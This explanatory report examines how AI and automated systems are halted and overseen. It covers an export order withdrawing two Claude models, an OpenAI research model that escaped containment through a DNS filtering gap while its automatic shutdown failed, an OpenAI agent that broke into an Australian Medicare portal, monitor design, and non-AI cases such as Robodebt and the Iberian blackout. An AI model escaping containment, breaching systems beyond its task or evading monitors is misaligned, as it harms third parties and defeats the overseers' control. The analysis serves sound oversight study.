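At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order under its national security powers over exports, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

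CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not asked for a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If companies build such checks, a similar order may not stop a model completely, because American users could stay connected.

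The evidence behind the order was in dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

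The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers regained access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The halt gave officials time for their review, and extra time is also the main benefit of a trading halt on an exchange.

### OpenAI's failed shutdown and its 35-second halt

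On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training in an environment closed off from the internet contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. It got out by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

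OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to abandon the run that had escaped and start a new one with better alignment training. It also postponed releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

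In November OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system of the same name, meant to stop a model's output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission until the system is working again.

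The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, about 168 minutes passed between the start of the trouble and the end of the run. If noticing and acknowledging the problem took as long next time, Control Room would cut the total to under 19 minutes, most of it spent noticing the problem. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, and stopping those services would affect far more people.

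### The Medicare breach

Being able to stop a system quickly doesn't help if nobody knows there is anything to stop. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below come from documents that a minister tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

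| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 15 September | 88 |
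| The prime minister's office has heard | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, after another of its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It then took four weeks to tell the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It emailed the disclosure to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long".

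Even with perfect information, Australia could have done very little beyond closing or repairing its own portal, because the agent ran on a foreign company's computers. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The law could require prompt disclosure, though it would be harder to enforce abroad.

### Voluntary access and voluntary pauses

The US government relies partly on companies' cooperation to see new models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of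 its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Companies have good reason to agree to such requests when they know the Commerce Department can remove their products in an evening. The power to halt can therefore influence companies even when the government doesn't use it, which is the best argument for treating it as a means of steering.

But early access leaves large gaps. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet the government ordered the withdrawal soon afterwards. Access before release would not have revealed the danger to Medicare either. The agent used an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), and it did its damage during training.

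Another weakness of voluntary pauses is that a company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might warrant such a pause. Both companies were slowing or restricting some releases, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A joint pause would solve the competitive problem, but competition law could prohibit it as an agreement to restrict supply. TechSpot reports that both companies' chief executives have called for a slowdown, and that their calls have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

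### Where the supply of computing narrows

Governments could also act further up the supply chain, where even fewer companies operate. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI, and a few companies own the largest data centres. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to limit China's access to advanced chips.

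Blocking the supply of chips is a slow way to stop AI systems, because installed chips keep running for years. It is also imprecise, since a shortage delays a hospital's research along with a weapons programme. And because AI development and chipmaking are concentrated in a few countries, most governments have little of their own to shut down. Australia, for example, has no leading AI laboratory and no advanced chip factory.

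The concentration matters most for training the strongest models, since running a finished model takes far less equipment. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The developer has no way to delete the copies other people have made. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the weights online, and they kept circulating despite Meta's requests to remove them. Open models trail the strongest closed ones by months, so a government that acts only on closed models mostly delays the spread of an ability.

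### Agents that do not stop cleanly

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and that the system then come to rest in a safe state. This suits a factory press, which is safe once it stops moving, better than it suits an AI agent. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving 10,000 patients' records from one database to another, doctors may be left with two incomplete databases. The safest response might be to let the agent finish, or to have a person take over.

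Undoing an agent's work can be harder than stopping the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a version of Claude that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Restoring the software to an earlier version would not have recovered the console. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Any one of those sales could have been a sensible discount, so a supervisor watching for a single serious error would have had no clear moment to stop the agent.

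Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems stay much the same after launch and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. Agents fit neither assumption well. The company that supplies the model could cut it off for every customer but may not know what one customer's agent is doing. The customer can see what the agent is doing but cannot change the model. Enforcement is divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay intervention. Many agents do not count as high-risk, so the stop-button requirement does not cover them.

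### Why stopping becomes more expensive

Stopping a system does more harm as people come to depend on it, even if the danger from the system stays the same. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to arrange appointments, and the system makes a harmful mistake in 1% of them. If the hospitals switch it off, their staff take over as many appointments as they can, without making such mistakes, and patients lose the rest. Over the years the system handles more appointments, and the hospitals eventually stop replacing staff who leave, so patients would lose more appointments in a shutdown.

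| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments the AI arranges each day | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Appointments staff could take over | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmful mistakes avoided per day of halt | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Appointments lost per day of halt | 0 | 3,000 | 8,500 |
| Appointments lost for each mistake avoided | 0 | 60 | 94 |

In year 1 it makes sense to stop the system for any harmful fault. By year 5 stopping it is worthwhile only if one mistake does more harm than 94 lost appointments. In general, if the AI arranges A appointments, staff could take over C of them, and a share e of the AI's appointments go wrong, stopping the system loses (A − C)/(eA) appointments for each mistake it avoids. As the share staff could take over shrinks, this number approaches 1/e, which is 100 in the example and 10,000 for a fault that affects one appointment in 10,000.

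An institution can reduce the number of appointments lost in a halt by keeping spare capacity. If the hospitals still had enough staff in year 5 to take over 4,500 appointments, the formula gives a loss of 50 appointments per mistake instead of 94. A second AI system from another company could also take over appointments, provided it did not share the fault. Either kind of spare capacity looks wasteful until someone needs it, so an institution under pressure to save money will be tempted to give it up.

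The June withdrawal caused little disruption by this measure. Anthropic says that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, but both withdrawn models were new, and the company's other models stayed online. The next such order could be more disruptive. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, which will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products for finance, healthcare and the public sector. Another partner, DXC Technology, will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Once those systems depend on one model, a minister who wants to withdraw it will face the kind of choice governments faced in 2008, when they rescued financial firms because letting them fail seemed worse.

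A large enough danger would still justify a halt at almost any level of dependence. But officials must usually decide while the evidence is disputed, as it was in June. Patients notice immediately when a halt cancels their appointments, but may never find out if it protected them from harm. Officials are therefore likely to wait for stronger evidence as dependence grows, which will lengthen the response lag even if the switch gets faster.

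### Which abilities the cases show

| Case | Seeing | Stopping | Redirecting | Revising the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weak, since officials acted on disputed evidence | Strong | Little sign of it | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | Strong, with an alert within 15 minutes | Weak at first, better since | Some, with a new training run and tighter containment | None |
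| Medicare breach | Very weak | None, because the agent had finished | Some, once the agency began to secure its portal | Possible, if parliament passes a law |

OpenAI came closest to steering because it attached conditions to its own restart. It had to confirm that its fixes worked and do more adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to break the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and in September it judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. The Commerce Department had the authority to impose conditions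 from outside, but by Anthropic's account, the department's letter did not specify the problem, so the company had no clear instructions about what to change.

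## Whether oversight can be automated without losing control

OpenAI's new shutdown system lets one AI model halt another without waiting for a person. Many proposals for overseeing fast systems extend this idea. Machines would monitor millions of routine events, while people set the limits, judge unusual cases and decide when to change the goal. In Ashby's terms, the software would amplify the variety of a small staff. Europe's electricity grid has relied on this division of labour for decades, mostly successfully. But when Australia's government automated its checks on welfare recipients, it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of them.

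### How a power grid corrects itself

Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large station fails, generators across the connected network slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 hertz (cycles per second). Most of continental Europe shares one frequency, so a power station in Portugal can detect a failure in Poland by measuring the frequency of its own current.

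The fastest reserves respond to that measurement without instructions from anyone. According to Next Kraftwerke's *Frequency Containment Reserve (FCR)*, a German power trader's guide, they respond when the frequency leaves the range from 49.99 to 50.01 hertz and must reach full power within 30 seconds. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 50. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, a rulebook of the European grid operators' association, gives that job to an automatic controller in each area. Every one to five seconds, the controller works out how much more power its area should supply:

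correction = −(ΔP + K × Δf)

ΔP is the area's exports minus its planned exports, Δf is the frequency minus its target, and K is the extra power the area supplies for each hertz that the frequency falls. Suppose three areas each have a K of 5,000 megawatts per hertz, and a 300-megawatt power station fails in one of them. The frequency falls by 0.02 hertz, and each area's fast reserves supply 100 megawatts. The two healthy areas now export 100 megawatts more than planned, so their correction is −(100 − 100) = 0. The area with the fault exports 200 megawatts less than planned, so its correction is −(−200 − 100) = 300, which equals the power it lost. Only the area with the fault is therefore told to replace the lost power, even though no controller has information about the other areas' power stations.

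People work at a slower pace above these two layers. Grid operators manually call up further reserves, which can take up to 15 minutes to respond. If the frequency stays more than 0.1 hertz off target for five minutes, a coordination centre telephones the operators whose areas are causing the problem. After ten minutes, it holds a conference call. Operators can also freeze their controller or replace its output with a value they choose. They set the target and the size of the reserves, so they steer the grid without following each correction.

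The grid has two advantages that few social systems share. Engineers can tell from a single number whether supply matches demand across the continent, and they know which way each response will move that number.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

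Voltage is the electrical pressure on the lines, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. Equipment can lower it by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Protective switches then disconnected plants, which ended their absorption and raised the voltage further.

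The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice, and operators' countermeasures calm them but raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
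| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces begin to disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had mainly expected a power shortage. Disconnecting some customers corrects a shortage by bringing demand back into line with supply, but it does not lower the voltage and can raise it by reducing the load on the lines.

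Human operators had the right equipment but not enough time to use it. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which staff switched on and off by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use, partly because staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. The operators had also asked for more thermal plants, including gas plants, to help control the voltage, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

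Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed the power companies. It found that some plants had disconnected while the voltage was still within the permitted range and that others had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The expert panel also found that several conventional plants had missed their reactive power targets and faced no financial penalty for doing so. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not monitor, made matters worse by switching off automatically.

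Automatic and human control both failed. The automatic controls responded to frequency when the danger was voltage, and the people who could see the voltage could not act within 78 seconds. The panel recommended automating the reactors and adding rapid voltage changes to the defence plans. It took almost eleven months to publish its final report, but a quicker answer might have been wrong. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes the panel's finding that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid, although some commentators had blamed a lack of it.

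### What people miss when they check a machine

Grid operators supervise a system, whereas laws on automated government usually ask a person to check each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such checks, 23 of them laws or bills. The weakest restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can comply by having someone click "approve". Others let an official overrule the software. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

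Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all these policies that people can reliably catch a machine's mistakes. One reason people miss these mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. When a computer aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

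Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
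| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The bias affects police work too. In trials of live facial recognition in London, the software produced 42 matches. Officers considered 26 of them credible, but researchers could confirm only eight.

Overruling an algorithm more often does not necessarily improve decisions. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. Explanations of an algorithm's answers sometimes increase people's trust in answers that are wrong.

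Green would have the main human judgment made before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human checks work, and win approval after a public review. This would give people more time to think than someone handling hundreds of cases a day has. But if the software kept changing, the agency would have to seek approval again whenever the evidence went out of date.

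### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret, ignore or reverse its output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not reduce the bias much, since Green cites research in which it persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

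Companies have until December 2027 or later to comply. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the technical standard for human oversight was still a confidential draft in early 2026, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also warn that training by trial and error could teach an agent to evade oversight. In their view, a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

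Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding level of oversight requires a person to take over when the system fails. The next also requires the person to catch the system's errors, and the highest requires the two together to do better than either alone. A company could test which level its staff reach by giving them cases with known answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

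### Ten errors among ten million decisions

Even perfect reviewers would miss rare errors, because they can check only a small share of the decisions, but they would find common errors quickly. Suppose an agency's software makes 10 million decisions a day, and staff check 1,000 of them at random. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about ten errors. The chance of it containing none is about 1 in 23,000, so the staff will almost certainly discover the problem on the first day.

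If only one decision in a million is wrong, the software makes ten errors a day, but the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 0.1%. On average, the staff would find their first error after 1,000 days, by which time the software would have made about 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one on a given day, they would have to check about 2.6 million decisions. At five minutes per check, that would take about 27,000 people, compared with ten for the original sample.

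Even if staff find no errors in a sample of 1,000 decisions, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. In a system that makes 10 million decisions a day, that would still allow about 30,000 errors a day.

A second program could read all 10 million decisions and pass the suspicious ones to the staff. Suppose it flags 1,000 decisions a day, including nine of the ten errors. The staff could then find nine errors a day instead of almost none, with the same workload. But 99% of the alarms would be false, so the staff may get used to dismissing them. They also learn nothing about the tenth error from the flagged cases. AI monitors have already missed misbehaviour that people discovered later.

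Airport security has a partial answer to both problems. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the screeners spot. An agency could similarly plant deliberate errors among its decisions to test both its monitoring program and its staff, but this would test only for the kinds of errors that somebody has already thought of.

People affected by automated decisions can find errors that nobody thought to check for. If a rare error affects ten people a day and one in ten complains, the agency will hear about it once a day on average. Complaints can therefore reveal a rare fault far sooner than random checks, as long as somebody with the power to correct it pays attention. But people won't complain about mistakes that benefit them or that they never learn about, and many complaints will be unfounded.

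### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared what people had reported earning while on benefits, as far back as 2010–11, with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not provide records, the software spread their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Without the manual checks, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

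This method, called income averaging, produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that the department overpaid the student by A$400 a fortnight, and the student receives a bill for A$5,200 despite owing nothing.

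Warnings came from inside and outside the government. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at another department advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. By the end of 2016, the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017 but remembers thinking, "they can't possibly have done that" (ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

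Members of a welfare appeals tribunal rejected the method in many cases. But each ruling cancelled or changed only one person's debt, so the department could leave the scheme as it was. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that several inquiries by oversight bodies did not stop it either.

Deanna Amato, a local council worker in Melbourne, learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund to pay it. Legal aid lawyers helped her take the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded the case and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The court declared her debt unlawful.

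Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It agreed to refund the approximately A$750 million it had collected, and to pay A$112 million in compensation after a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry begun in August 2022, heard from 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also criticised two oversight bodies, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The commission's 57 recommendations included setting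 up a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

The response lag was 52 months, about 35 of them after criticism had become widespread. The main weakness was in acting on the fault rather than detecting it. Recipients, lawyers and tribunal members had all identified it, but the officials and ministers who could have ended the scheme chose to continue it until a recipient, her lawyers and a court made them stop.

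Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Better software might have produced fewer false debts, but it would not have given the tribunal the power to halt the scheme. It might even have kept the scheme running longer, since fewer people would have had reason to complain.

### AI on the regulators' side

Regulators mostly use AI to search and sort. At the European Central Bank, a program called Heimdall reads questionnaires from candidates for bank boards and flags possible problems for supervisors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has used software to scan about 100,000 websites a day for likely scams. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year.

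These tools let a small staff cover far more material, but a regulator gives up more control when software chooses whom to investigate. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others, although it did not collect data on race. Much of the gap came from how the authority looked for wrongly claimed tax credits. Choosing cases by total unpaid tax would have reduced the gap. Even with more accurate software, the authority would still have had to choose between these goals.

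### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies run their own monitoring programs on computers that outsiders cannot inspect, so a regulator cannot easily tell how well the monitors work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope it has agreed with the company.

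The evaluators may publish their findings, but with limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic lost most of its best evidence to redactions before publication.

Embedded evaluators strengthen oversight because they can see things that a company would not otherwise disclose, but they cannot order the company to do anything. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot withdraw their access by ending an agreement.

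Legal authority does not guarantee independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks. AI evaluators could develop the same habit, especially if they hope to work for the laboratories later. Governments could reduce this risk by giving evaluators a legal right of access and moving them between companies every few years.

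### What people need to stay in control

Automated oversight needs tools that do not fail in the same way as the system they monitor. A monitor that runs on the same AI model as the system may miss the same errors. Monitors also need separate measurements. Spain's grid operators could not see most rooftop solar panels, so a second program using the same data would have missed them too.

People also need a way to challenge automated decisions and get the system behind them changed. Robodebt's victims could appeal, and many won, but the department could keep using its method however many cases it lost. Parliament could require an agency to suspend a method once a tribunal had rejected it a set number of times, unless the agency appealed and won. If the threshold were low, a few mistaken rulings might halt a useful program, so the agency's appeal would have to be quick.

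Someone must still be able to recognise a wrong answer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed to the decline. An agency could protect its staff's skills by having them decide the cases in its daily sample before they see the software's answer. This would also reduce automation bias and give the agency a fair comparison between its staff and its software.

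Finally, people need the authority and the means to switch back to manual work. Grid operators have both, but restoring power after the Iberian blackout was harder than they expected. Attempts to restart the grid locally failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. The expert panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years. A welfare agency could run a similar test by processing one office's claims without software for a week to see whether it still had enough trained staff.

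Australia's ministers could have switched Robodebt off at any time, but they had counted on the money it would recover. The power to suspend an automated system should therefore not belong only to those who benefit from keeping it running. A court is independent, but it can't act until somebody sues, as Deanna Amato did over Robodebt. An auditor or ombudsman with the power to suspend a system could act on the first hundred complaints.
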